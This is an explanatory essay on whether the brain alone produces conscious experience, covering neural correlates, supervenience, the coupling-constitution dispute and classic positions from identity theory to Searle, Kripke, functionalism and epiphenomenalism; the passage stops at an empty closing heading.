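# Whether the Brain Is the Source of Conscious Experience

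## What it means to locate experience in the brain

An experience is a state that feels like something to be in, such as seeing red, tasting coffee, having a toothache or dreaming of a fall. Philosophers call this phenomenal consciousness, to distinguish it from other senses of "conscious", such as being able to report a fact or reason about it. Few people doubt that the brain has a great deal to do with experience, but there is disagreement about whether the brain is enough. According to Noë and Thompson (2004), two philosophers who criticise the majority view, most neuroscientists assume that every experience has a neural process whose occurrence is sufficient for it, and that understanding this process would explain how the brain produces consciousness. Opponents hold that the living body, the perceived world or something non-physical also helps to produce experience or forms part of it.

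Suppose a woman looks at a red rose in sunlight. The petals absorb most of the light and reflect mainly the long wavelengths, which her eye focuses on the retina. Cells there turn the light into electrical signals, which travel along the optic nerve and through the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, to the visual cortex at the back of the head. Meanwhile, her heart supplies her brain with blood, and small muscles move her eyes over the flower. She sees red. Ordinarily, removing the rose, the light, the eye, the brain or the rest of the body would end or change the experience, so all five matter. But something can matter by helping to produce the experience, as a match produces a fire, or by being part of the experience, as the burning gas is part of the fire. People who say that experience is in the brain put the brain in the second group and the other four in the first.

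### Where it seems to be, what causes it, what it consists in

"Where is consciousness?" can be a question about where an experience seems to be, what causes it, or what it consists in, and these questions can have different answers. A flower's red seems to be on its petals, and a toothache seems to be in a tooth. But in *Spreading the Joy?* (2009), the philosopher Andy Clark points out that we can't infer from feeling a pain in a tooth that the tooth is part of the machinery of the pain. He quotes the philosopher Jesse Prinz, who mentions phantom limbs. People who have lost an arm can still feel pain in it, even though the place where the pain seems to be contains only air.

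Clark's warning rests on the difference between vehicle and content. The content of a mental state is what the state is about, and its vehicle is the physical process that carries it. Someone who thinks that the beach is far away is thinking about a distant place, but on most materialist accounts the neural activity that carries the thought is entirely in the head. Clark treats the perception of motion in the same way. The motion is usually out in the world, while the activity that realises the perception is, by the standard account, in the head. Neuroscientists can place key parts of that activity in one visual area, called MT or V5, and damage there can leave a patient seeing the world as a series of still moments. In the garden, the red flower over there is the content of the woman's experience, and most of the argument about the location of her experience is about its vehicle.

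Thomas W. Clark (2019), a different philosopher with the same surname, argues in *Locating Consciousness* that it is a mistake to look for experience in a particular place. He holds that a physical thing must be open in principle to observation or measurement by more than one observer. Pain exists only for the person who has it, and nobody finds it by examining a brain at any magnification. He explains this by treating experience as a kind of content, the terms in which a brain's model presents the world, and says that the content of a representation generally isn't found among the things it represents. He takes an example from Daniel Dennett. After staring at a picture of an American flag with green and white stripes, a person sees a red stripe, although there is no red stripe on the wall or in the brain. An apple has a position, a mass and a chemical composition, but according to Thomas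 Clark, the red that a person experiences on looking at it has no position.

The weak point is the step from experience to content. Someone can agree that the red of the afterimage has no location and still locate the episode of seeing it, much as a sentence's ink is on a page although its meaning is not. Thomas Clark himself accepts that scientists can find the physical vehicles of content. Even if he is right that experience has no location, by his own account it accompanies only certain kinds of physical processing that represent the world and control behaviour. So the claim that experience is in the brain still stands as a claim about what experience depends on, which is how most of its defenders now put it.

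### Supervenience and the minimal basis

Philosophers call this dependence supervenience. One set of facts supervenes on another when the first cannot differ unless the second differs. The picture on a newspaper page supervenes on the ink, because two pages with exactly the same ink in the same places cannot show different pictures. Experience supervenes on the brain if two people in exactly the same brain state cannot differ in what they experience, whatever surrounds them. In *Brain in a Vat or Body in a World?*, Thompson and Cosmelli (2011) quote the philosopher Thomas Metzinger's version of this claim, that fixing every property of the right neural process also fixes the properties of the experience, even if the outside world changes a good deal.

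Experience supervenes on the brain if it cannot differ without some difference in the brain. The strength of this claim depends on what "cannot" means. In *What is a Neural Correlate of Consciousness?*, Chalmers (2000) separates what the laws of nature allow from what a person can coherently conceive. He thinks it almost certain, as a matter of natural law, that a being with his brain state would have the same sort of experience as he has. He also thinks one can arguably conceive of any physical process occurring without any experience. Somebody may therefore accept that experience supervenes on the brain and deny that experience is physical. This is one reason supervenience is a weaker claim than identity, the claim that the experience and the brain process are the same thing.

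Anything that supervenes on the brain also supervenes on the brain plus the garden, and on the whole universe. The claim worth arguing about therefore concerns the smallest set of physical facts that suffices for an experience, its minimal basis (philosophers say "minimal supervenience base"). In a passage that Thompson and Cosmelli quote, the philosopher Ned Block, who defends the orthodox view, asks what is "a metaphysically necessary part of a metaphysically sufficient condition" of the experience. Finding the minimal basis means starting with a condition that guarantees the experience and removing every part that can go without losing that guarantee. On the brain-only view, what remains lies entirely within the brain and central nervous system.

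### Neural correlates, core and total

Neuroscientists call the minimal basis the neural correlate of consciousness, and they look for it in two ways because "conscious" applies to both creatures and states. A creature is conscious if there is something it is like to be that creature, and a state is conscious if there is something it is like to be in it. The woman in the garden has creature consciousness before she notices the rose, and seeing it adds another conscious state. Under deep anaesthesia she would have neither kind of consciousness. To study creature consciousness, researchers compare waking people with people in a coma or under anaesthesia, or compare waking with dreaming. Thompson and Cosmelli report that this work points to the thalamus and the brain stem. To study conscious states, researchers keep their subjects awake and vary what they experience, and this work points to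 particular regions of the cortex.

Binocular rivalry is the best-known method for studying states. An experimenter shows a face to one eye and a house to the other. The subject sees the face for a few seconds, then the house, then the face again, rather than a blend of the two, even though the images stay the same. Block's *Consciousness, accessibility, and the mesh between psychology and neuroscience* (2007) uses the example of the fusiform face area, a patch on the underside of the temporal lobe, where activity rises when the subject sees the face and falls when the subject sees the house. Chalmers describes the work of Nikos Logothetis and colleagues, who trained monkeys to press bars to show which of two patterns they saw. In the primary visual cortex, the first part of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes, many cells kept responding to a pattern that the monkey was not reporting.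 Further along, in the inferior temporal cortex, almost all the relevant cells switched when the monkey's report switched. The primary visual cortex is therefore a poor candidate for the correlate of what the monkey sees, and the inferior temporal cortex is a better one.

Neuroscientists now mostly define a neural correlate as the smallest set of neural events jointly sufficient for a given experience. Chalmers explains the reasons for each part of such a definition. It does not require the events to be necessary, because two different neural systems might each suffice for pain, and then neither would be necessary. It does require that no proper part of the correlate also suffices, because otherwise the whole brain would be the correlate of every experience. Redundancy in the brain still creates a problem for this definition. If many small groups of cells in one area carry the same information,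 each group might qualify alone. Chalmers suggests that where the groups always change together, researchers should count their union as the correlate.

It is harder to say in which range of cases the correlate must be sufficient for experience. Chalmers remarks that a correlation cannot exist in a single case. In everyday life the retina, the primary visual cortex and the inferior temporal cortex all change in step with what a person sees, because each drives the next. They stop changing together only in unusual situations such as binocular rivalry. But the range cannot include every unusual case, since almost nobody believes that a piece of inferior temporal cortex, cut out and kept active in a jar, would see anything.

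Philosophers distinguish the core neural correlate of an experience from the total one. Block (2005), in *Two neural correlates of consciousness*, defines the total correlate as the one that is sufficient by itself for the experience, and the core correlate as the part of it that distinguishes this experience from others. For seeing motion, the core is probably activity in area MT in a loop with earlier visual areas. For seeing a face, it may be activity in the fusiform face area. The rest of the total correlate is neural background. Block thinks all experience may share a single background, in the connections between the cortex and the upper brain stem, including the thalamus. The evidence he finds most convincing is that different general anaesthetics all seem to disable connections to the thalamus. He also cites Björn Merker's work on children born with almost no cortex, who may have this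 background with little or no particular content.

Thompson and Cosmelli take Block to equate the core correlate with the minimal basis. By his own definitions that cannot be quite right, because the minimal basis has to suffice for experience and a core isolated from the rest of the brain would not. The brain-only view is better read as a claim about the total correlate. Thompson and Cosmelli object to that version too, saying that even a total correlate generally suffices only given certain background conditions, which normally include the rest of the body and the environment. The brain-only theorist will reply that the body and the environment merely keep the neural process going. Judging that reply requires a clear account of the difference between keeping a process going and being part of it.

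### Causes, constituents and enabling conditions

A cause of an experience brings it about without being part of it, whereas a constituent is part of what the experience consists in and so must be present for as long as the experience lasts. Block illustrates the difference with bananas. Carbohydrate is a constituent of a banana, while air and light are needed for bananas to exist but are not part of them. Likewise, he says, blood flow in the brain is a causal condition of consciousness, while activation of the upper brain stem is much more plausibly a constituent.

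Something is not a constituent of an experience just because it lasts as long as the experience. Blood flows through the woman's brain the whole time she looks at the rose, but that does not make the blood flow a constituent of her experience. However, anything that can end before the experience does is not a constituent. Light from a star may reach an observer after the star has gone, so the star is a cause of what the observer sees but not a constituent of it, unless a person can see what no longer exists.

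An enabling condition is something without which there could be no experience at all, but which does not settle which experience occurs. Blood flow is the usual example. The distinction between enabling and specific conditions cuts across the one between causes and constituents, and readers of this literature can easily mistake the one for the other. Block himself calls the background part of the total correlate "enabling conditions" in 2005, and in 2007 he treats activity in the upper brain stem as a likely constituent. The two statements are consistent once the distinctions are set out side by side, here as a brain-only theorist would fill them in:

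| | Affects which experience occurs | Enables any experience at all |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Light from the rose; a turn of the head | Blood flow |
| Constituent | Core correlate, such as activity in visual areas | Activity in the upper brain stem |

Opponents of the brain-only view would move some entries from the top row to the bottom. Alva Noë is the most prominent of those who would move the skilled use of the body. In *Action in Perception* (2004) he treats seeing as something a person does, by drawing on a practical grasp of how things look as one moves, and concludes that to perceive as human beings do, "you must have a body like ours". Block, who reviewed the book in 2005, objects that Noë has mistaken a cause of experience for a constituent. In Thompson and Cosmelli's account of the objection, perceptual experience does depend on having a body and moving it skilfully, but this dependence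 may be causal. On this view, a pattern of brain activity directly determines the experience, and if that pattern came about in some other way, the experience would too, with or without the movement.

The dispute depends on that last conditional, which Block asserts and Noë denies. Thompson and Cosmelli think Block has mistaken a way of explaining perception for a thesis about its physical basis. On their view, perceiving is interacting with the world, and once a theorist accepts this description, it makes little sense to leave the body out of the mechanism. This is a fair point about explanation, but it does not refute Block's reading, because Noë also makes a claim about the physical basis of experience. In a passage that Andy Clark quotes, he writes, "Experience is realized in the active life of the skillful animal", and what realises experience is its physical basis.

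The philosopher Susan Hurley drew a similar distinction in different terms. In *Perception and Action* (2001), she writes that the traditional picture treats perception and action as merely instrumentally related, meaning that each is a means to the other. Turning the head is a means of seeing a rose, and seeing the rose is a means of picking it. Hurley holds that the two may be more than instrumentally interdependent, because both depend on the same circular processes linking input and output. Andy Clark applies her vocabulary to the whole dispute. When a turn of the head brings a new object into view, the experience unsurprisingly changes, but the new content may still have a purely neural vehicle, in the activity that the movement caused. Experience then depends on the movement only instrumentally. It would depend on the movement non-instrumentally only if the movement were part of the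 vehicle, which Clark equates with being what Block calls a constituent.

### Coupling and constitution

Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa gave the mistake Block accuses Noë of making its best-known name, the coupling-constitution fallacy. *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* criticizes Andy Clark and David Chalmers's extended mind hypothesis, which holds that a notebook someone constantly consults and trusts can be part of that person's memory. Adams and Aizawa argue that people who defend the hypothesis point to an object that interacts closely with a thinker and wrongly conclude that the object is part of the thinking. They illustrate the mistake with someone who explains that a pencil thought that 2 + 2 = 4 because it was coupled to a mathematician. Similarly, neurons make muscles contract by releasing a chemical messenger, but the neurons are not part of the muscle and the release is not part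 of the contraction.

Clark denies that he and Chalmers committed the fallacy. He says they never inferred that one thing is part of another merely because it drives it, but argued from the particular way the notebook and brain jointly control behaviour. He does think Noë commits it, by twice writing that the environment drives a mental process "and so" partially constitutes it. Clark's counterexample is a television. The incoming signal controls the picture from moment to moment, but the transmitter is not part of the smallest set of physical things that suffices for the picture. The screen would look the same if the transmitter were off and a recording supplied the same signal. Brain-only theorists hold that the rose and the light likewise drive the woman's experience without being part of the smallest set that suffices for it.

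The charge of fallacy proves less than its users sometimes suggest, because it blocks an inference without showing that the conclusion is false. Many things that interact with a process are also parts of it. The charge also applies inside the skull. The thalamus interacts closely with the cortex, but that does not make it a constituent of experience, and anyone who puts it in the bottom row of the table needs a further reason. Clark concedes this, saying that no one makes progress by simply asserting that the line falls between brain and body. Adams and Aizawa think the nature of the process itself decides the matter, so one needs a "mark of the cognitive", a theory of what makes a process cognitive. They admit that psychology has no well-established theory of this kind. *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy* (Piredda 2017), which defends the extended mind, treats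 the coupling charge and the missing mark as two of the main objections to it. The gap is wider for experience, because there is no agreed account of what makes a physical process an experience.

### What correlations can settle

Without such an account, it is natural to look for the line in the data, using the idea of screening off from probability theory. A screens off B from C when learning B doesn't change the probability of C for someone who already knows A. For example, if rain makes skidding more likely only by wetting the road, a driver who knows the road is wet learns nothing more about the risk of skidding from hearing that it rained.

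Apply this to the rose. Let N be the state of the woman's brain when she seems to see a red rose. Suppose N has a probability of 0.9 when a rose is in front of her and 0.1 when there is none (she may be dreaming or hallucinating), and that she has the experience exactly when N occurs. In a thousand trials, half of them with a rose, the expected counts are these:

| | N and the experience both occur | Neither occurs | Total |
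|---|---|---|---|
| Rose present | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Rose absent | 50 | 450 | 500 |

The probability of the experience is 0.9 with a rose and 0.1 without one. In the 500 trials in which N occurs, the experience occurs in all 450 trials with a rose and all 50 without one. In the 500 trials without N, it never occurs, whether or not a rose is present. Once we know whether N occurred, learning whether a rose was present doesn't change the probability of the experience, so N screens off the rose. The rose does not screen off N, because when we know a rose is present, learning whether N occurred changes the probability from 0.9 to 1 or 0.

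This result fits the brain-only claim that the rose affects the experience only by way of the brain, but it doesn't show whether N causes the experience or is identical with it. The counts would be the same whether N and the experience are two events, with a law without exceptions tying the second to the first, or a single event. Stimulating the brain directly would not distinguish the two accounts, because an experimenter who produced N with an electrode would get the experience on both. The counts also don't settle the direction of any causation, since the experience screens off the rose from N just as well as N screens off the rose from the experience.

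An imperfect correlation could distinguish the accounts, but only by counting against identity. Suppose the experience followed N in only 95 per cent of trials, whether or not a rose was present. N would still screen off the rose. Although N could still cause the experience, since causes sometimes fail to produce their effects, it could not be the experience, because then the two would always occur together.

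The table also depends on two assumptions. The first is that the 50 trials without a rose involved the same experience as the 450 with one, since a single column counts both. Anyone who thinks that seeing a rose and hallucinating one are different kinds of experience will reject that column, whatever the counts. The second is that the woman has a living body, as she did in all thousand trials. Because this never varied, the counts can't show whether her body is a constituent, a cause or an enabling condition of the experience. Thompson and Cosmelli observe that philosophers use the brain in a vat, a brain kept alive and stimulated without a body, to illustrate the idea that the body too is screened off. The case has to be imagined because ordinary observation never provides such a brain.

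### The main positions

Identity theorists hold that the woman's seeing red is identical to a process in her brain. Other defenders of the brain-only view think that the brain process causes or determines the experience without being identical to it. On the enactive view, her experience is an activity of the whole organism dealing with its surroundings, and the brain is only part of the basis of that experience. Phenomenal externalists say that someone with a brain exactly like hers could have a different experience if that person's surroundings or history were different. Naive realists go further and hold that the rose itself is part of her seeing it. On the transmission view, the brain channels, limits or filters a consciousness that it does not produce, much as a television set receives a broadcast made elsewhere.

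## Experience as a brain process, or as something the brain causes

The trials with the rose left open whether the woman's brain state, N, produces her experience of red or is that experience. In the 1950s the philosophers U. T. Place, Herbert Feigl and J. J. C. Smart argued that such a brain state is the experience. John Searle later argued that brain processes cause experience, but that experience is also a feature of the brain. Searle and the identity theorists agree that a second brain in exactly state N would have exactly the same experience, so neither side needs to include the rose or the rest of her body in the minimal basis.

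### Tables, clouds and lightning

When Place published *Is Consciousness a Brain Process?* in 1956, many philosophers and psychologists were behaviourists, who treated talk about the mind as talk about what people do or are disposed to do. He agreed with them about knowing, believing and wanting, but thought their account failed for pains, mental images and the way things look, which seem to be inner processes of some kind. He asked whether accepting inner processes commits someone to dualism, the view that there are mental events over and above physical ones.

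Place thought his opponents confused two uses of "is." "A square is an equilateral rectangle" is true by definition, but "his table is an old packing case" is true because of what the table happens to be made of, which people can learn only by looking. Place meant "consciousness is a process in the brain" as a claim about composition. Such a claim can be true even though people describe their pains without knowing they have brains. It can also be true even though "he is in pain but nothing is going on in his brain" contains no contradiction, just as "he has a table but no packing case" contains none.

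He also needed a rule for deciding whether two descriptions that apply together refer to one thing or two. Physicists identify lightning with the motion of electric charges that accompanies it, but nobody identifies the tides with the phases of the moon, although they are correlated too. According to Place, the difference is that the moving charges directly explain what people on the ground observe, since they give off the light that leads people to report a flash. The moon moves the water, but it has no such direct connection with measurements of the tide. To identify the woman's experience with N, a physiologist would therefore have to show that N explains what she reports about her experience.

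That rule settles the matter only if her reports are all there is to explain. Someone who thinks the felt redness also needs explaining will say that a perfect account of why she says "red" could still leave it out. Place answered that this demand rests on a mistake. He quoted the physiologist Charles Sherrington, who had traced the chain of physical causes from the sun through the eye to the cortex but could not fit into it the person's experience of seeing a bright disc in the sky, which gives no hint of a brain. Sherrington inferred that there were two series of events, one physical and one psychical. Place called the mistake the phenomenological fallacy. People commit it when they suppose that descriptions of how things look describe the literal properties of objects on an inner screen.

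Place denied that someone who reports a green after-image is describing a green object, in the brain or anywhere else. On his account, she means only that she is having the sort of experience she normally has when she looks at a green patch of light. In *The Properties of Conscious Experiences*, a later exchange with John Beloff, Place dealt in the same way with a pain in an amputated toe, which only appears to be in the toe. Beloff had argued that nothing true of an experience could be true of an electrochemical event, and that two things with different properties can't be identical. Place accepted the second claim, but the only differing property he found in Beloff's argument was that experiences are known through introspection. He replied that this property belongs to the way a person arrives at a description, not to the event described.

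### Smart's translation and the argument from simplicity

Smart (1959), in *Sensations and Brain Processes*, adopted Place's thesis and made it more precise. He used "is" to mean strict identity, as in "7 is the smallest prime number greater than 5". He argued that people could talk about aches without knowing about neurons even if aches are brain processes, just as an illiterate peasant can talk about lightning without knowing about electricity.

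Smart thought the hardest objection was one he credited to Max Black. When astronomers discovered that the Morning Star is the Evening Star, they could already pick out the planet in two ways, by its appearance in the morning and by its appearance in the evening. Likewise, if someone discovers that a sensation is a brain process, people must pick out the sensation by some property, such as the yellowness of the after-image. That property seems to be non-physical, so a dualist could accept that the sensation is a physical event and still hold that it has a non-physical property.

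Smart replied with a topic-neutral translation, one that leaves open whether its subject is physical. On this translation, someone who reports a yellowish-orange after-image is saying roughly "there is something going on which is like what is going on when" she really sees an orange in good light. Similarly, "someone is in the room" can be true because the doctor is there, even if the speaker has never heard of doctors. Smart saw that his reply works only if people can report that one thing is like another without being able to say in what respect, and he was not sure that they can. A critic can add that any two brain processes are alike in some respect, so the translation has to mean alike in the respect that matters, and it is tempting to say that this respect is how the experience feels.

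Smart's positive reason for identity was simplicity. He thought science was on its way to explaining everything about living things in physical terms, except sensations. If sensations were merely correlated with brain processes, extra laws of nature would have to connect them, and each law would tie a sensation to an arrangement of perhaps billions of neurons, whereas all other known basic laws relate simple things. Smart borrowed Feigl's term "nomological danglers" for sensations connected in this way, because they would hang off the system of laws without explaining anything else in it. Identity makes the extra laws unnecessary, since no law is needed to connect a thing with itself.

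He was careful about what experiments could contribute. Whether experiences are processes in the brain, the heart or the liver is an empirical question, and he thought the evidence overwhelmingly favoured the brain. Whether they are brain processes or non-physical effects of brain processes is not, because every observation would come out the same. He compared the second dispute with one over Philip Gosse, a Victorian naturalist who held that God created the earth about 4000 BC with the fossils already in the rocks. No evidence can refute Gosse, and scientists reject his view because it leaves millions of facts unexplained. (William James, a founder of American psychology, thought the correlations were equally compatible with a brain that transmits consciousness without producing it.)

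As Smart acknowledged, the appeal to simplicity has force only if no good argument shows that experiences and brain processes differ. It also gives the brain-only view limited support, because simplicity is a reason to accept one thing rather than two correlated things, but it doesn't settle how much of the body that one thing includes. Smart's comparison rules out the heart as an alternative to the brain, but opponents in the present debate propose the brain together with the rest of the organism.

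Feigl reached a similar position by another route. His 1958 essay, reissued with a postscript as *The "Mental" and the "Physical"* (1967), was the longest early defence of identity theory. Closer to Truth calls his version a "double knowledge" theory in *Feigl's Double Knowledge of Raw Feels*. On this view, a person knows her experience by having it, a neuroscientist knows it through instruments and theory, and both know the same event. By 1967 Feigl admitted to "second and third thoughts", though he still found the basic idea scientifically plausible.

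David Lewis thought identity theorists did not need to appeal to simplicity. In *An Argument for the Identity Theory* (1966), he began with the premise that a state's typical causes and effects make it an experience of a certain kind. If physical events have only physical explanations, then some physical state has those causes and effects, and the experience is therefore that state. The argument is valid, so critics must reject a premise, and most reject the claim that having certain causes and effects is all it takes to be a pain.

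### Searle's combination of cause and feature

Searle, in *The Problem of Consciousness*, gives his solution to the mind-body problem in two parts. Brain processes cause conscious states, and conscious states are higher-level features of the brain. He calls the position biological naturalism because he regards consciousness as a biological phenomenon like digestion. (The neuroscientist Anil Seth has since given the same name to a view that ties experience to life itself.)

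On the face of it, the two parts conflict:

1. Brain processes cause experience.
2. Nothing causes itself.
3. So experience is not identical to the brain processes that cause it.

Identity theorists avoid the conclusion by rejecting the first premise as stated. They hold that a thorn, a nerve signal and earlier brain events cause a brain process, and that this process is the pain rather than its cause, just as lightning is a motion of charges. Searle accepts all three lines but denies that they lead to dualism, because a system can have a feature that its own parts cause. The behaviour of a table's molecules makes the table solid, and solidity is a feature of the table, not a second object. Single neurons don't think, just as single water molecules aren't wet. Robinson (2023), in *Searle and Subjectivity*, quotes Searle's remark that consciousness is emergent only in the "utterly harmless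 sense" in which the liquidity of water is.

Effects usually come after their causes, but a table's solidity exists at the same time as the arrangement of its molecules. In *Philosopher John Searle on Brain-to-Consciousness Causality* (2022), Paul Austin Murphy explains Searle's position with the example of a table denting a rug, which shows that a cause (the table's weight) can exist at the same time as its effect (the dent). But the table and the rug are two objects, so someone could prevent the dent by sliding a board between them, whereas nobody can stop the table from being solid without changing its molecules.

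Jaegwon Kim made this objection in a 1995 article, later translated in a Brazilian journal as *Causação Mental no “Naturalismo Biológico” de Searle* (2014). Causation suggests a mechanism, a lapse of time and a chance to intervene, and Kim finds none of these between a thing's small-scale and large-scale properties. Other philosophers therefore call this relation supervenience or determination, and Kim wonders why Searle insists on causation.

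Kim's more serious objection is to what Searle says about reduction. Most philosophers would agree that experiences are higher-level features of the brain, but they dispute whether these features are anything over and above the lower-level ones. Searle says that nobody can reduce experience to neural properties. Kim replies that this is exactly what property dualists believe, even though Searle strongly rejects the label.

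Suppose the woman pricks her finger, and the pain makes her feel annoyed. On Searle's account, one brain process causes the pain and another causes the annoyance. The annoyance then has two sufficient causes, the pain and the second brain process. Any experience caused by another would likewise have two sufficient causes. If the pain makes her drop the rose, biologists would have to include pain among the causes of movement alongside nerve signals, and no purely neural theory of movement could be complete. Searle answers that these are explanations of the same events at different levels. Kim accepts that an event can have several explanations but doesn't see how it can have several complete causes.

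Searle's answer works for tables because a table's solidity is nothing more than the way its molecules hold together, so the two levels don't compete. He can't say this about experience without becoming an identity theorist. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), he argued that scientists reduce heat or solidity by setting aside how it feels and keeping the underlying physics, but that they can't do this with experience because the feeling is what they want to explain. Paul Churchland, reviewing the book in the *London Review of Books*, thought this was an old argument that philosophers had already answered. Whoever is right, the table shows only how a reducible feature can depend on a system's parts without being an extra object, and Searle denies that experience is reducible.

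### Kripke on necessity

Place and Smart both said that experiences merely happen to be brain processes. As Scott Soames explains in *Kripke on Mind Body Identity* (2015), Saul Kripke thought they were wrong about that, and wrong about lightning and heat as well. Kripke's argument depends on the idea of a rigid designator, an expression that picks out the same thing in every possible situation. "Benjamin Franklin" is rigid, whereas "the inventor of bifocals" is not, since someone else might have invented them. Philosophers use "C-fibre firing" as a stand-in for whatever neural process turns out to go with pain. (Real C-fibres are thin nerve fibres that carry pain signals towards the spinal cord.) With that stand-in, the argument runs:

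1. "Pain" and "C-fibre firing" are both rigid designators.
2. If two rigid designators pick out the same thing, they pick out the same thing in every possible situation. So if pain is C-fibre firing, it could not have been anything else.
3. It seems possible for C-fibres to fire without any pain, or for someone to feel pain without C-fibres.
4. Nothing explains this away as a mere appearance.
5. So pain is not C-fibre firing.

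The argument depends most on its fourth premise, as a comparison with heat shows. It also seems possible for there to be molecular motion without heat, although heat is molecular motion. Kripke's explanation is that people who think they are imagining this are really imagining molecular motion that doesn't *feel* hot to anyone. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2011) lay out why the same explanation fails for pain. If nobody feels C-fibre firing as pain, there is no pain, because pain and the feeling of pain are the same thing. This undercuts Smart's reply to people who could imagine feeling pain after turning to stone, which was that he could imagine lightning not being electrical.

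Kripke's *Naming and Necessity* (1980) extends the worry to particular events, such as Jones's pain at six o'clock and the firing of Jones's C-fibres at that moment. An identity theorist therefore can't avoid it by giving up claims about kinds of experience and brain process.

Most identity theorists now agree with Kripke that if an experience is identical to a brain process, it is necessarily so, and *Heat and Pain Identity Statements and the Imaginability Argument* names Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro among them. They reject the step from what seems possible to what is possible. Tyndal, for one, argues that misleading intuitions and experiences make pain without C-fibres seem plausible. A common version of this reply builds on Feigl's double knowledge. People think about pain in one way by having it and in another through neuroscience, and reflection alone cannot connect the two. Pain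 and the neural process would therefore seem separable even if they were one thing, so the fact that they seem separable is no evidence that they are two. This reply defends the identity theory but gives no new reason to believe it.

Even if Kripke is right, his argument only partly undermines the brain-only view, because experience could still depend on the brain by natural law, as Chalmers thinks it does. The argument also doesn't help opponents who want to include the body, because it is just as easy to imagine a whole organism's activity without any experience.

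### Putnam's octopus

In *Psychological Predicates* (1967), Hilary Putnam objected that if pain is a certain kind of brain process, then every creature that feels pain must have that kind of process. But mammals, reptiles and octopuses probably all feel pain, and their nervous systems are very different. Putnam thought it overwhelmingly likely that at least one mental state, perhaps hunger, occurs in both a mammal and an octopus with different physical correlates. One such case would refute the claim that the state is a single kind of brain process. Philosophers call the occurrence of the same mental state in different physical forms multiple realisation.

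Identity theorists can narrow their claims, so that human pain might be one kind of process and octopus pain another. Similarly, temperature in a gas is the average energy of motion of its molecules, and temperature in empty space has to be something else, but the temperature of a gas is still a physical property. The narrower theory, however, doesn't explain what a human and an octopus have in common when both are in pain. William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale answered in 1999 that Putnam's comparison is uneven, because he described mental states broadly enough for human hunger and octopus hunger to count as the same, but described brain states so finely that they count as different. Researchers constantly treat brain areas in different species as the same area, and they often use the similarities to work out what the human area does.

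Philosophers cannot decide by reflection alone how finely to describe a pain. If an octopus's pain feels different from a person's, an identity theorist would expect the underlying processes to differ too. In any case, the objection that different processes can underlie the same pain does not count against neural correlates, since a correlate only has to be sufficient for an experience.

### Levine's explanatory gap

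In *Materialism and Qualia* (1983), Joseph Levine turned Kripke's argument about what is possible into one about what people can explain. Ordinary people think of heat as whatever expands metal, boils water and produces a certain sensation. Once physicists show how moving molecules expand metal and boil water, nothing is left to explain about why heat is the motion of molecules. Neuroscientists may similarly explain how firing C-fibres make people wince and pull away, but people also think of pain as something that feels a particular way. The neuroscientists' account doesn't explain why the firing should feel that way, or like anything at all. Levine concluded that there is a gap in understanding, but not that pain is something other than C-fibre firing.

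Maxwell had already recognized part of this gap in *Understanding Sensations* (1968), which defends the brain-process theory but rejects Smart's version of it. He held that no physical theory can describe certain facts about sensations, even though they are brain processes. McGinn, in *Searle on Mind and Brain*, doubts Searle's claim that neurons are related to thinking as molecules are to liquidity. Someone who knows how water molecules slide past one another can work out that water will flow, but nobody can yet work out from the firing of neurons that a person will see red. Searle thinks an explanation may still come, since scientists once found it just as mysterious that chemistry could produce life. He accepts that it may take a revolution in neurobiology.

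An identity theorist can reply that identities don't need explaining. It makes sense to ask how people found out that Mark Twain was Samuel Clemens, but not why Mark Twain was Samuel Clemens. If pain is C-fibre firing, then anyone who asks why the firing comes with pain is assuming that there are two things where there is only one. But people accept that Twain was Clemens because it explains other facts, such as why the two were always in the same place. The case for identifying pain with C-fibre firing rests on correlations that Smart himself thought a dualist could accept. The reply therefore works only for someone who already has other grounds for accepting the identity.

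### Functional roles inside and outside the head

Putnam proposed that a woman in pain and an octopus in pain share a functional state. Functionalists define a mental state by its causal role, meaning its typical causes and effects and its interactions with other mental states. Pain, on this view, is roughly the state that bodily damage causes and that leads to distress and efforts to make it stop. Anything that catches mice is a mousetrap, whatever it is made of, and likewise any state that plays this causal role is pain.

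How much this loosens the tie between pain and neurons depends on whether pain is the role or the state that fills it. Lewis thought it was the state. If C-fibre firing fills the role in humans, then human pain is C-fibre firing, and the identity theory still holds for each species separately. Most functionalists identify pain with the role, so that being in pain means having some state that plays it. Neurons then matter to human experience because they happen to fill the role, and anything else that filled it would serve as well. Searle thinks this leaves out the subjectivity that is essential to experience, and he considers it a common mistake to believe that the right computer program is enough for consciousness.

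Block proposed the best-known test of functionalism in 1978. He imagined the whole population of China linked by radio, with each person doing the work of one neuron, so that together they duplicate the causal organisation of a brain for an hour. It seems absurd that the nation would feel a pain that none of its people felt. Functionalists answer that a mass of neurons would seem just as unlikely to feel anything if we did not already know that it does. That is a fair reply to the intuition, but it gives us no reason to think the nation would feel pain.

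A causal role can extend beyond the skull. Functionalists can describe the role of seeing a rose narrowly, from the signals that enter the brain to the signals that leave it, or broadly, from the rose itself to the hand that picks it. The narrow role lies entirely inside the brain. On the broad description, two people with identical brains could be in different functional states because their brains interact with different things. But a broad role doesn't by itself put the experience outside the head, just as a mayor's role can involve a whole town even if the mayor never leaves the office.

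To get further, someone has to argue that the thing filling the role also extends beyond the brain. Clark and Chalmers argued this for memory, using the example of a notebook. If a loop through eye, hand and rose did the job that defines seeing, a functionalist who has said that the material doesn't matter would have no obvious ground for refusing to count the loop. She could reply that the job requires something faster and more tightly integrated than any loop through the world, but that would be a claim about the details of the role, and she would need evidence for it. So functionalism fits the brain-only view if the relevant roles turn out to be narrow, but it gives no reason to expect that.

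### An experience that causes nothing

Epiphenomenalists believe that the brain causes experience and that experience causes nothing. The nineteenth-century biologist T. H. Huxley compared consciousness to a locomotive's steam whistle, which the engine powers but which doesn't help move the locomotive. The view follows from three claims that many people find attractive: every bodily movement has a sufficient physical cause, movements don't regularly have two sufficient causes, and experiences aren't physical. Identity theorists reject the third claim. They hold that the woman's pain makes her drop the rose because the pain is an event in her brain. Kim's argument pushes Searle toward accepting all three claims, although Searle insists that consciousness affects behaviour.

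An epiphenomenalist must say that the woman's experience of red plays no part in causing her to say that she sees red. Her words could still be reliable, since N causes both the words and the experience. But she would have said the same thing without the experience, so it is hard to see how her words, or anyone's, could be evidence that experience exists. Few philosophers accept this consequence willingly, and it is the main reason to want the experience to be identical to N, or related to it in a way close to identity.

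### How philosophers divide

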